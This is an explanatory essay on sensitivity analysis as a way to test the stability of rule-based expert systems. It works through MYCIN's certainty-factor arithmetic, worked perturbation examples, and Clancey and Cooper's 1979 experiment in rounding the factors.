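# Sensitivity Analysis as a Test of AI System Stability

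## What does a sensitivity test ask of an AI system?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much a computation's result depends on its exact input values. To test an AI system this way, the tester takes a case the system has already handled, makes a small deliberate change (a perturbation), runs the system again and compares the new output with the original. An output is fragile if it changes greatly under a perturbation that should not matter, and anyone relying on that output has reason to wonder what else would have changed it.

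John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, made an early argument for running this test on AI software in a NASA contractor report, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988). He urged testers to determine whether "very similar inputs can produce wildly different outputs", and he traced many of the concerns about AI software at the time to that possibility. NASA's Langley Research Center was interested in cockpit aids for civil aircraft that would diagnose faults in flight or advise the crew on fuel and thrust. No such aid had been built yet, so Rushby drew his examples from existing AI programs, chiefly expert systems, which perform specialised tasks normally done by human experts.

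### Facts, rules and the engine that applies them

Most expert systems of the period were rule-based, meaning they drew conclusions by applying IF-THEN rules to facts about a case. The best documented is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes how MYCIN worked in 1975, when it had 200 rules. By 1978 it had almost 500.

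A fact in MYCIN consists of an object, an attribute of that object and a value. The object might be an organism grown from a patient's blood, the attribute its Gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups) and the value "gram-negative". The physician supplies some facts by answering questions at the terminal, and the program infers others from its rules.

One of those rules, RULE037, applies when an organism's identity is not certain and the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. The rule then gives "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly a rule or a fact supports or opposes a conclusion. Rushby calls the factors written into rules confidence factors. A physician who agreed with RULE037 still couldn't tell from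 the phrase "strongly suggestive" that the factor should be 0.8 rather than 0.75 or 0.85.

A separate program, the inference engine, matches the rules against the facts and adds the conclusions to the system's record, where other rules can use them as conditions. For instance, once the system has identified an organism as bacteroides, RULE060 recommends treatment by listing five drugs with a number beside each, from 0.99 for clindamycin down to 0.27 for carbenicillin. If any condition of a rule is false, or if the engine cannot establish whether it is true, the engine ignores the whole rule.

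A small change could have a large effect because a rule does not fire at all if one of its conditions only just fails, and later rules then cannot use its conclusion. Rushby identifies two other sources of sensitivity. First, at many points in its search, an inference engine has several applicable rules and must choose which to apply first, using a "conflict resolution" strategy. Minor variations in the form of the input, or even irrelevant material elsewhere in the rule base, may change that choice, and the search may then reach a different result. Second, the way a system combines its certainty factors may make the output highly sensitive to small differences in what the user entered.

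### What the tester changes

Rushby recommends starting from test cases that a careful developer would already have. Some are randomly sampled from the expected use, some come from the system's stated requirements, and some are meant to exercise every rule at least once. The tester then perturbs these cases systematically, and Rushby names three things to perturb.

The tester first varies the input values. If a patient's record gives the dose of a drug as 1.5 grams, the tester reruns the case with 1.6 grams and changes nothing else. Small changes are easy to make to numbers, but many of MYCIN's inputs are categories, and there is no small step from gram-negative to gram-positive. In their survey *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation*, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) count this mixture of numbers and symbols among the features that make expert systems hard to validate, since techniques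 designed for numerical output may not work for symbolic output. Sensitivity tests face the same difficulty with inputs, because somebody has to decide which categories are similar enough for a switch between them to count as a small change.

The second target is the certainty attached to an input, in systems that let the user state one. For example, a physician looks at a slide and enters "rod" as the shape of the organism, with a certainty of 0.8. The tester keeps "rod" but changes the certainty to 0.7. One would expect this sort of difference between two competent people looking at the same slide.

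Rushby's remaining target is inside the system. The tester leaves the patient's data unchanged, changes the factor on RULE037 from 0.8 to 0.7 and runs the test cases again. A large change in output would mean that the system's advice depends on a number its builders could easily have set differently. Rushby wanted assurance that the precise values chosen did not unduly influence the system's behaviour, except where there was a good reason to be precise. MYCIN's RULE145 seems to be such an exception. It concludes, with a factor of 1, that certain drugs, including clindamycin and erythromycin, are not potential therapies for a patient with meningitis. Reducing that factor to 0.9 would turn a definite exclusion into strong advice against these drugs, and a physician might well want the output to reflect the difference.

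*Sensitivity Analysis*, a short teaching note from the University of Texas, omits the exception. It says that an expert system should be relatively insensitive to small changes in inputs or certainty factors, and that high sensitivity indicates bad design. That seems right as a default, but it goes too far as a general rule, because high sensitivity may also show the tester which few numbers in a system deserve care.

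### Stability, accuracy and repeatability

A sensitivity test measures stability, and a stable system can be consistently wrong. An example that O'Keefe and O'Leary use to criticise percentage scores also illustrates this point. Roughly 95 to 98 percent of firms do not go bankrupt in any one year, so a system for predicting bankruptcy might classify 90 to 95 percent of firms correctly while finding no more than a quarter to a half of those that fail. An extreme version would be a program that labels every firm solvent whatever its accounts contain. Changing the accounts never alters its output, so it passes any sensitivity test. It also scores at least 95 percent for accuracy, even though it misses every bankruptcy.

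Rushby was troubled by a less obvious problem, accuracy without stability. Testers establish accuracy on particular cases and then expect the system to do about as well on similar, untested ones. If very similar inputs can lead to very different outputs, a correct answer on one case is weak evidence about similar cases, so Rushby calls extrapolation from test cases "very risky" for this kind of software. In a sensitivity test, testers run the system on some of those similar cases.

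Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output each time. Rushby treats it separately from sensitivity and ties it to the conflict-resolution strategy. Because the order in which the engine applies rules can affect the result, he proposes a test mode in which the engine follows every successful line of reasoning instead of stopping at the first. The commercial expert-system packages of 1988 had no such mode, but some offered a choice of strategies, so a tester could approximate it by running each case under all of them. In Rushby's view, different outcomes for the same input are not necessarily a fault, because they may be equally acceptable, but someone has to investigate and decide.

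Repeatability is worth checking first because, if a system already gives different outputs for an identical case, a tester who sees a different output after a perturbation cannot tell whether the perturbation caused it.

### Why so few cases, and what perturbing them adds

The test appealed in large part because it avoided the need for expert judges. The natural way to check a system meant to match human experts is to have experts judge its answers, but experts are slow, busy and inclined to disagree. *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account by MYCIN's developers of their own three studies, describes these difficulties. In the first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed 15 cases, and some objected to the time it took. For the second, the developers recruited ten evaluators, half of them from outside Stanford, and paid each a small honorarium to work through 15 patients' charts. Some took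 more than 12 months to return their booklets. Both studies found about 75 percent approval of MYCIN's advice, but the developers could not say whether that was a poor result or close to the best anyone could achieve, because they had no ratings of human physicians for comparison.

The third study compared MYCIN with human prescribers while hiding the source of each recommendation. O'Keefe and O'Leary write that MYCIN and nine human prescribers each handled the same ten cases, and eight evaluators rated the resulting 100 recommendations. Rushby reports that the experts judged MYCIN correct in 65 percent of cases and that no human prescriber scored above 62.5 percent. If each evaluator rated all ten of a prescriber's recommendations, each prescriber received 80 ratings, and MYCIN beat the best human by two. The study is reasonable evidence that MYCIN performed about as well as the human prescribers,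 but ten patients are very few for learning where it would go wrong.

Rushby cites those ten cases when he complains of the "very small numbers" of formal tests behind well-known systems. His other example is R1, a program that worked out how to configure the components of VAX computers, for which he counts 50 cases. The original plan was for 12 human experts to examine 50 orders in each round of testing. Each round instead used the last ten orders received, and after five rounds R1 went into routine use. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and modifying 40 to 50 percent of them. Many of the test orders had been trivial, and nobody had looked for difficult ones.

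Rushby argued that tests on this scale showed that a system could perform like an expert, but not how often it performed badly. He made the same point in a workshop paper that year, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988), which opens with the reminder that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" Looking for bad behaviour also takes less work than grading good behaviour, because a reviewer who only has to spot implausible results can get through far more of them than one who must weigh two respectable treatment plans against each other.

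Perturbation requires little of an expert's time. Suppose that experts have judged ten cases, each with twenty numerical inputs. Moving every input once up and once down, one at a time, produces 400 further runs. The computer does nearly all the work, and an expert needs to review only the runs in which the output changed. O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend the method when few or no case studies are available. They start from a single case whose reasoning and result an expert has already accepted, alter its inputs individually or in sensible combinations, and have the expert assess whether each change in output is reasonable. Some of their variants need even less judgment. For example, if other considerations dominate a financial case so strongly that one figure should have no effect, the tester can set that figure to its extreme values and check that the output does not change.

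Rushby observes that AI systems at the time generally came without requirements or specifications, so their users often had no idea what the correct behaviour should be. A sensitivity test can begin without a correct answer, because it compares the system's output with its own earlier output. If the output changes, somebody must still judge whether the change was justified, but that question is narrower than which treatment is best, and usually easier.

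Perturbation cannot make up for a poor choice of test cases. O'Keefe and O'Leary insist that the number of cases matters less than how well they cover the inputs the system will meet, and the variants of a case all lie close to it. If R1's developers had perturbed their trivial orders a thousand times, they would still have learned little about how the system handled harder ones.

The method's efficiency also depends on what Rushby calls a predisposition in favour of continuity, the assumption that small variations in input should produce correspondingly small variations in output. He warns that this assumption may be dangerous where, for example, superficially similar symptoms should lead to very different diagnoses.

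In 1988 this was a proposal with little evidence to support it. The only result Rushby could cite came from MYCIN's developers, who had varied the confidence factors in their rules and found that the exact values made little difference. He therefore included "Investigate the value of sensitivity analysis" in his list of near-term research.

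## How is the test run on a system of rules?

The tester chooses the base cases, runs each one and records the output, then decides what to perturb and by how much. The tester then runs the perturbed versions, compares their outputs with the originals, traces each large change to the rule that caused it, and decides whether the change is a fault. Tracing a change requires following a certainty factor through the rules by hand, using multiplication and two short formulas.

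### Preparing the runs

Together, the base cases should exercise the rules that matter most. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995), a draft guide for people who build and test expert systems for transport, suggests collecting typical and critical inputs from experts, running them and logging which rules fire. The log can also reduce the number of runs in a sensitivity test. The agency tested its methods on PAMEX, an expert system for road maintenance with 327 rules. If each rule had one factor, moving every factor once up and once down would take 654 runs per base case. But if a rule did not fire, its factor was not used in the calculation, so in most systems the tester can skip it.

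The tester should record the final advice and the certainty of each intermediate conclusion. Some perturbations greatly change these certainties without changing the advice, and the intermediate values show where a change began.

A perturbed run may also need facts that the original run never used. MYCIN checks a rule's conditions in order and stops at the first one that fails. If a perturbation lets that condition pass, the program moves on to the next and may ask a question it did not ask originally. The tester therefore needs the patient's full chart as well as the transcript of the original run.

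No single step size suits every number. The Federal Highway Administration says that differences of 0.1, and possibly 0.2, between the factors on similar rules are probably a matter of expert judgment. That makes 0.1 a reasonable first step for a factor of 0.8, but subtracting it from a factor of 0.1 would in effect delete the rule. A step of 0.1 would also be coarse for some of MYCIN's rules on meningitis. Victor Yu, who developed those rules, graded weak clinical evidence in steps of 0.05, according to e-mails from 1976 reproduced in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers.

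### How certainty passes through a rule

MYCIN multiplies the certainty of a rule's premise by the factor on the rule, and the product is the rule's contribution to its conclusion. A premise with several conditions is as certain as its least certain condition. Shortliffe describes an organism that is gram-negative with certainty 1.0, rod-shaped with certainty 0.8 and aerobic with certainty 0.6. A version of RULE037 with just these three conditions has a premise certainty of 0.6. Its factor is 0.8, so it contributes 0.48 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

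Suppose a tester now lowers the certainty of "rod" from 0.8 to 0.7. The conclusion does not change, because 0.6 is still the lowest of the three certainties. Raising the certainty of "aerobic" from 0.6 to 0.7 lifts the conclusion to 0.56. An unchanged output may therefore mean only that some other condition was weaker, and the same perturbation could change the output in a case where "rod" was the weakest.

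A condition counts only if its certainty is above 0.2. Shortliffe writes that the developers chose this threshold empirically, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes it as a practical addition that was never part of the theory. Without it, the program would have pursued further rules on very weak evidence and asked the physician more questions, with little effect on the result.

The threshold applies again when the conclusion of one rule becomes a condition of another. Some of MYCIN's conditions test that a value has not been established, and these succeed when its certainty is 0.2 or below. A conclusion whose certainty rises from 0.20 to 0.21 can therefore switch some rules on and others off. These negative conditions also count as fully certain whenever they succeed, so a rule with a factor of 0.8 and only one such condition would contribute its whole 0.8 when the value's certainty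 is 0.20 and nothing when it is 0.21.

### Combining two rules

When two rules support the same conclusion with contributions X and Y, the combined certainty is

X + Y(1 - X).

The first rule leaves a gap between X and 1, and the second closes a share Y of that gap. In an example from *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), calls from two neighbours support the conclusion that Mr Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. The call from Dr Watson, a practical joker, has a factor of 0.5, and the call from the more reliable Mrs Gibbons has a factor of 0.9. Together they give 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

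If a tester raises Watson's factor by 0.1, to 0.6, the result rises by only 0.01, to 0.96, because Mrs Gibbons's call left only a tenth of the gap to certainty. In general, a change in one supporting rule changes the conclusion by that amount times 1 - X, where X is the combined support from the other rules. Changing one rule therefore has little effect on a conclusion that the others strongly support.

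When one contribution is positive and the other negative, the formula is

(X + Y) / (1 - min(|X|, |Y|)),

where |X| is the size of X without its sign. Support of 0.55 against opposition of -0.5 gives 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1.

### A worked example

Consider a system with one rule, R1, under which A supports a hypothesis H with a factor of 0.4. The user is 0.50 certain of A. The certainty of H is then 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is exactly at the threshold and not above it, so the system rejects H. (MYCIN held certainty factors internally as whole numbers up to 1000, so a rounding error could not have pushed this 200 over the line.)

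The tester first raises the certainty of A to 0.55. H rises to 0.22, and the system accepts it. The tester then restores A to 0.50 and changes the factor on R1 from 0.4 to 0.42. H is now 0.21, and the system accepts it again.

Suppose we add a second rule, R2, under which B supports H with a factor of 0.3, and B is certain. R2 then contributes 0.30, and the combined certainty of H in the base case is 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.44.

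| Run | H from R1 alone | H from R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: A at 0.50, R1 at 0.40 | 0.20, reject | 0.440, accept |
| A at 0.45 | 0.18, reject | 0.426, accept |
| A at 0.55 | 0.22, accept | 0.454, accept |
| R1 at 0.38 | 0.19, reject | 0.433, accept |
| R1 at 0.42 | 0.21, accept | 0.447, accept |

With both rules in place, moving the certainty of A by 0.05 no longer matters. R2 supplies a certainty of 0.30 for H, and changing R1's factor can't take H below that unless the factor becomes negative. R1 is the same rule in both columns, so its sensitivity depends on the case as well as on the rule. If every base case included B, the tester would never find that R1 alone can decide the outcome.

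This protection is real only if B is a separate piece of evidence. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died in the Chernobyl disaster. If all the reports came from one telephone interview, they should count for much less than three independent reports, but the combining formula treats both cases the same. If each report contributes 0.6, together they give 0.936, and lowering one to 0.5 still leaves 0.92. A test that perturbs one report at a time would find the conclusion very stable, although the interview justifies only 0.6. To expose the problem, the tester has to perturb the interview, so that all the reports change together.

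A chain of rules can also unintentionally bring a conclusion close to the threshold. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives a chain with factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7. If the first fact is certain, the last conclusion has a certainty of 0.196 and fails the threshold of 0.2. Raising the first factor to 0.41 gives 0.201, which passes. None of the three factors is near 0.2, so nobody reading the rules would pick them out as sensitive.

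### When an input crosses a cut-off

So far the user has supplied the certainty of A directly. Suppose instead that A means "the patient has a fever" and that the system derives it from a temperature. At 38.0 degrees or above, the system concludes A with certainty, and below that it does not conclude A.

The tester changes the temperature from 37.9 to 38.0, a difference within the error of many thermometers. With R1 alone, this switches on the whole rule, so H goes from 0 to 0.40 and the system accepts H. In the earlier runs, a change of 0.05 in the certainty of A moved H by only 0.02.

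With R2 also in place, the same tenth of a degree raises H from 0.30 to 0.58, and the system accepts H both times. This change is much larger than the one from 0.20 to 0.21 that reversed the decision earlier. A tester would need to record both the decision and the certainty to catch this change and the earlier reversal.

The tester would also learn nothing about this cut-off by moving the temperature from 37.2 to 37.7. Evenly spaced perturbations can skip over sensitive values or stop short of them. The cut-offs in a rule-based system are written in its rules, so the tester can list them and try a perturbed value on each side. For instance, one PAMEX rule requires the quantity DV2 to be at least 15 and the quantity DV15 to be below 30, along with several other conditions. When all of them are met, the rule recommends two road treatments, each with a confidence factor of 0.8. If DV2 is exactly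 15, reducing it by one stops the rule from applying, and both recommendations disappear unless another rule supports them.

### When the combining formula is the cause

In the examples above, the tester can trace the change to a particular rule or cut-off. MYCIN's developers found a case where the problem was in the formula that combined the rules.

The first version of MYCIN kept two running totals for each hypothesis, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against, and subtracted the second from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes eight or nine rules that all support one hypothesis, with factors between 0.4 and 0.8. Their combined support comes to about 0.999. Then a single rule succeeds against the hypothesis with a factor of 0.80, and the result is

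0.999 - 0.80 = 0.199.

This result is below 0.2, so MYCIN rejected a hypothesis that eight or nine rules supported and one opposed. The developers found this counterintuitive and report that it occasionally led to incorrect inferences. A sensitivity test would have shown that the rejection was precarious, because with a factor of 0.79 on the opposing rule, the result is 0.209 and MYCIN accepts the hypothesis. Adjusting that one rule would only have moved the problem to another case.

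Bill van Melle, a member of the group, redefined the combining function to divide the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals, which is the formula for opposite signs given above. With 0.80 against, the result is now 0.199 / 0.20, or 0.995. With 0.79, it is 0.209 / 0.21, also about 0.995. From about 1977 the developers used the revision in all the systems built on EMYCIN, the general-purpose framework that grew out of MYCIN. It also let the program store one number for each hypothesis instead of two, and the order of the evidence still did not affect the result.

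Heckerman's probabilistic interpretation of certainty factors helps explain why the revision worked. He relates each factor to a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive factor CF corresponds to a ratio of 1 / (1 - CF), and a negative one to a ratio of 1 + CF. Combining two rules with the revised formula is then the same as multiplying their ratios, as Bayes' theorem requires when the pieces of evidence are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

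Support of 0.999 is then a ratio of 1000, and opposition of -0.80 is a ratio of 0.2. Their product is 200, which converts back to a factor of 0.995. The opposing rule divides the ratio by five, but the factor barely falls because 1000 is so far above 1, the ratio for an even case. Subtraction had treated 0.999 as only slightly stronger than 0.8.

The revised formula also has a sensitive region, where strong evidence on each side nearly balances. Support of 0.99 against opposition of -0.99 gives 0. If the tester changes the opposing factor to -0.98, the result is 0.01 / 0.02, or 0.5, so a step of 0.01 raises the result from 0 to well above the threshold. The likelihood ratios justify the jump, since that step halves the strength of the opposing evidence. However, a rule's author may not be able to tell -0.98 from -0.99, and the tester should use steps smaller than 0.1 for factors this close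 to 1 or -1.

Other systems combined their factors differently. Kopcso, Pipino and Rybolt (1988), in *A Comparison of the Manipulation of Certainty Factors*, found significant differences among seven commercial shells (packages that supply an inference engine to which the buyer adds rules), and between the shells and people doing the same task. The same rules may therefore produce different certainties in different shells, so the results of a sensitivity test on one shell do not necessarily hold for another. Wu (1997), in *Sensitivity Analyses In Knowledge Engineering*, warns of subtleties in the certainty-factor arithmetic that most shells used, and uses practical examples to show how sensitivity analysis can help validate a knowledge base.

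Even within one system, the way a developer writes down knowledge can change the result. In logic, "if A or B or C, then D" is equivalent to three separate rules that each lead to D, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* points out that the two versions give different certainties in MYCIN. If A, B and C are all certain and every rule has a certainty factor of 0.4, the single rule uses the strongest of its alternatives and gives 0.4, while the three separate rules reinforce one another and give 0.784. MYCIN's developers did not think the difference would matter much in practice, but a developer who tidies up the rules between test runs may introduce a larger change than any of the tester's perturbations.

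### Tracing a change and judging it

To trace a large change, the tester compares the logs of the original and perturbed runs, working backwards from the output that changed. The Federal Highway Administration recommends this order for checking a knowledge base, from the rules that set a final conclusion to the rules that set their conditions. In the fever example, H changed because R1 fired, and R1 fired because the temperature reached 38.0. The tester can confirm this by rerunning the case with the perturbed temperature but with R1's contribution forced back to its original value. If the original output returns, the change came through R1.

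The tester then decides whether the rule is wrong. If a factor is suspect, the tester can compare it with the factors on similar rules. The handbook gives the example of rules that share many conditions and reach the same conclusion with factors of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5. The 0.5 may reflect something an expert knows about that situation. It may also be a coding error, or come from a different expert who assigns numbers more cautiously.

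For larger rule bases, the handbook turns this comparison into a calculation. In the simplest case, each condition scores 1 in a rule that requires it, 0 in a rule that requires its opposite and 0.5 in a rule that does not mention it. The distance between two rules is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in these scores. Two rules are 0.5 apart if their only difference is that one has an extra condition, and 1 apart if their only difference is that one requires the opposite of a condition in the other. A statistical method then uses these distances to estimate each rule's factor from the factors on similar rules, and the tester examines the rules whose actual factor is far from the estimate.

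The handbook's method first splits every rule that contains an "or" into separate rules, which makes the factors easier to compare. But the tester should return to the original rules before running any cases, because in a system like MYCIN the split rules can give different certainties from the originals.

Under the handbook's procedure, a large discrepancy goes first to the project's own expert. If doubt remains, or if an error would have serious consequences, the question goes to several outside experts. The procedure gives most discrepancies low priority because they affect fine details of the knowledge base, not its main assumptions.

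This check would not settle the case of R1, because even if its factor of 0.4 matched those on similar rules, H would still be exactly at the threshold when A has a certainty of 0.50. It would help to ask an expert whether A, at that certainty and with no other evidence, should be enough for the system to act on H. An expert who has a firm answer can adjust the rule to put H clearly on one side of the threshold. If the expert considers the case a toss-up, the reversal may be acceptable, though the user should probably know that the decision was close.

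The expert also needs to know why the original author chose the number. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most of MYCIN's factors combined the probability of a conclusion with how serious it would be to ignore it. One rule suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can also infect burns. The rule gives *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. A tester who lowered the factor to match the evidence alone would remove a deliberate precaution.

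## Do the exact numbers on the rules matter?

The MYCIN result that Rushby cited came from a 1979 experiment by Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper. MYCIN's experts had chosen most of its factors by judgment. The program gave good advice anyway, and its developers wondered how much its decisions depended on those choices.

### Rounding every factor

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes the experiment. Clancey and Cooper repeatedly ran the ten meningitis cases from MYCIN's formal evaluation against human prescribers, each time rounding every factor in the rules to a coarser scale. With five intervals, each factor became 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 or 1000 on MYCIN's internal scale, and with two it became 0, 500 or 1000. They rounded negative factors the same way. The rest of the program worked as usual, so the certainties it calculated from the rounded factors could still take any value.

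At the end of a case, MYCIN lists the organisms to treat, cutting the list off at the largest gap in certainty, and then chooses drugs to cover them. Clancey and Cooper counted how often the list changed and how often the therapy did. In the table below, the cases with a new organism list include those with a new therapy. The second column is calculated from the scales and does not appear in the published results. Rounding to n equal intervals moves a factor by at most half an interval, or 1/(2n).

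| Intervals | Largest possible change to a factor | Cases with a new organism list (of 10) | Cases with a new therapy (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 9 | 3 |

The developers concluded that MYCIN's rules were not "fine-tuned" and did not need to be, and that the factors could change by 0.2 in either direction.

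They had expected something like this because of how MYCIN used its factors. Its chains of inference were short and the premise of a rule was often certain, so a factor seldom went through several multiplications. For all but a few key attributes, a conclusion often came from a single rule, so the combining formula wasn't needed. Both points explain why an error in one factor would not grow as it passed through the system. They do not explain why the decision would stay the same, because a conclusion that rests on one rule has no other support to offset the error. Its distance from the threshold of 0.2 protects it. If a rule has a factor of 0.8 and a certain premise, the factor can fall by 0.5 and the conclusion will still stand at 0.3.

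Therapy was more stable than diagnosis. The developers attributed this to the medicine, since one drug covers many organisms and a different list of suspected organisms often calls for the same prescription. The Texas teaching note *Sensitivity Analysis* adds that MYCIN "plays it safe" by treating for every organism with a certainty above 0.2, so changing the order of those organisms makes little difference to the treatment.

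When rounding changed the therapy, the new one was not necessarily worse. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the ten prescribers in the formal evaluation, including MYCIN, produced an average of 4.2 different treatments per case, even counting equivalent treatments as one. Any two of the expert evaluators disagreed about whether a treatment was acceptable roughly four times in ten. One changed therapy in ten cases is small by comparison. But ten cases cannot rule out much. If they were a random sample, and rounding changed the therapy in 26 percent of all cases, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no change in ten.

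### How far the factors moved

The claim that factors could change by 0.2 goes further than the experiment did. Of the five scales, only the one with two intervals could move a factor by 0.2 or more, and rounding to that scale changed nine of the ten organism lists.

Many factors did not change in the milder trials. Apart from 1, used for rules that conclude with certainty, the most common factors in MYCIN were 0.8 and 0.2. The developers suspected that experts liked 0.8 because it seemed less binding than 0.9, and 0.2 because of the threshold. All three values are on both the ten-interval and five-interval scales, so rounding did not change them. On the ten-interval scale, rounding could change only factors between the tenths, such as 0.15 or 0.25, and by at most 0.05, but one organism list still changed.

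The coarser scales did change the common values. With four intervals, 0.2 becomes 0.25 and 0.8 becomes 0.75. With three, they become about 0.33 and 0.67. A conclusion has to exceed 0.2 to count, so a single rule with a factor of 0.2 fails the threshold before this rounding but can pass it afterwards. With two intervals, 0.2 becomes 0, which in effect deletes the rule, and 0.8 becomes 1, which treats strong evidence as proof.

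That last trial was therefore very harsh, and it is impressive that seven of the ten therapies did not change. The experiment gives good support to the view that MYCIN's prescriptions did not depend on fine distinctions between factors, but much less support to the same view of its diagnoses. A more careful conclusion would have been that changing factors by up to 0.1, while the most common ones stayed fixed, altered three of the ten organism lists and none of the therapies.

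### The argument over small factors

Clancey had used the figure of 0.2, with a restriction, in 1976, three years before the experiment. It appears in e-mails in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, where the group argued about Victor Yu's finely graded meningitis rules. Yu gave weak signs factors such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, intending several of them together to carry a conclusion past the threshold. Clancey and Bruce Buchanan, another developer, thought these numbers were too precise.

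Clancey wrote that the existing system tolerated changes of 0.2 in its factors as long as the factors stayed above 0.2, meaning only that the same rules would still run and succeed. For example, if a rule's factor drops from 0.6 to 0.4, its conclusion can still serve as a condition for other rules. He expected the numbers to matter a great deal below 0.2, because there accumulated small contributions decide which rules succeed.

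Two rules with factors of 0.1 and certain premises give a combined certainty of 0.19, just short of MYCIN's threshold of 0.2. Raising both factors to 0.11 gives 0.208, which passes. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN developers' book, uses two such rules for *Streptococcus* to illustrate that rule writers sometimes set factors with the threshold in mind. When factors are chosen so that the result falls just short of the threshold, a small increase in them can push it over.

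Jan Aikins, also on the project, worried that Yu's system was "somewhat fragile" and that a doctor in Boston might damage it by adding a rule. She doubted that medical science was exact enough to define ever finer factors, and thought that defining them rigorously would invite disagreement from experts elsewhere. Yu welcomed such disagreement. He said that the program dealt with human lives, so the group needed to know if a physician on the East Coast had data against one of his factors. He also thought that an outsider would find it easier to add a meningitis rule than one of the older rules on blood infections, because the meningitis rules came with reference points for choosing a factor. When Aikins complained that this work took time away from adding medical knowledge, Yu cited the parable of the houses built on rock and on sand (Matthew 7:24–27).

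Yu also asked Clancey why the system should be insensitive to its factors, and objected that this was certainly "not true for the meningitis rules". The two men were largely talking about different parts of the scale. Clancey repeated that he had meant only factors above 0.2, and only whether rules ran and succeeded. He excluded any calculation that used the factors in percentage cut-offs, and asked whether Yu had other sensitivities in mind.

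By then Clancey had decided that Yu's numbers were not the main problem. In a memo two days later he argued that it mattered more whether the rules were independent, meaning that each could add its evidence without regard to the others. His example used three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A cloudy sky and a forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain each support rain with a factor of 0.1, while summer opposes it with a factor of -0.9. MYCIN's original formula combined the three into -0.71. Clancey's own belief, given all three facts, was 0.5, because he expected neither clouds nor such a forecast in summer and so gave them far more weight then.

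Small adjustments cannot repair these rules. The revised formula, which MYCIN adopted later, gives -0.88, even further from Clancey's figure. For the forecast and summer alone, he wanted a certainty of 0.21. Under the revised formula, that would require raising the factor on the forecast from 0.1 to 0.921, which would make the rule absurd in winter. Because the forecast means more in summer, the system needs a rule with both as conditions. A test that varies only the factors would not reveal this fault, since every version of the system would contain the same three rules.

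Such rules assume that a piece of evidence changes belief by the same amount whatever else the system already knows. Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, calls this assumption the modularity axiom. Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, point out that MYCIN's developers said at the end of their own book that many of MYCIN's rules lacked this kind of independence.

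In the memo that ends the printed exchange, Clancey softened his position. He now accepted a factor below 0.2 as long as the rule was independent. He even thought such a rule was more likely to be independent, since its author evidently saw little use in combining the observation with others. He was still wary of distinguishing 0.05 from 0.15.

The 1979 experiment used meningitis cases, so it bears on Yu's objection. The organism list that changed on the ten-interval scale could only have changed because of factors that fell between tenths, and Yu had been grading evidence in steps of 0.05. On the three-interval scale, factors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 all become 0, so rules that weak have no effect. Half of the organism lists and one therapy changed in that trial, although the larger factors had also moved and may have been responsible. Yu seems to have been right that the diagnoses were sensitive,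 but the patient would usually have received the same drugs.

### What later writers made of the result

MYCIN's developers mostly summarised the experiment carefully. *The Problem of Evaluation* says that it helped convince them that the details of the factors mattered less than the content and structure of the rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that experts needed no more than four or five degrees of strength, and that someone writing a rule could be indifferent between 0.7 and 0.8. The five-interval trial supports this for therapy. The same chapter warns against treating the order of closely ranked hypotheses as precise, because it depends too much on subjective factors. The changes in the organism lists are consistent with that warning.

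The chapter also traces the dispute with Yu to two styles of setting factors. In one, experts rely on their general experience and assume that about as many factors will be too high as too low. In the other, they set each new factor by comparing it with those on similar rules. The developers believed the experiment had shown that neither style needs precise values. But errors can cancel out only when several rules contribute to a conclusion, and in MYCIN a conclusion often came from a single rule.

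Later papers soon dropped these qualifications. Doyle (1983) wrote of an "experimentally observed insensitivity" to changes in the chosen values, without separating therapy from diagnosis. Ng and Abramson (1990) made a much stronger claim in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, writing that MYCIN's diagnoses were in general identical "with the certainty factor engine on or off" and citing the pages that report Clancey and Cooper's results. Those pages describe no trial with the engine off. MYCIN combined its factors in the usual way throughout, and only the numbers on the rules were coarser. The two-interval trial came closest to switching the engine off, and nine of the ten diagnoses changed in it. The claim would be more accurate if it were about therapy, although three of the ten prescriptions in that trial also changed.

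### Dawes and the flat maximum

Ng and Abramson cite MYCIN alongside research in psychology that seemed to show the same thing. Much of it concerned linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a weight and add up the results. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the example of predicting whether a couple is happy by taking how often they make love and subtracting how often they argue. The weights are 1 and -1, and nobody calculated them. In a study of 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the story and calls such models "almost laughably simple".

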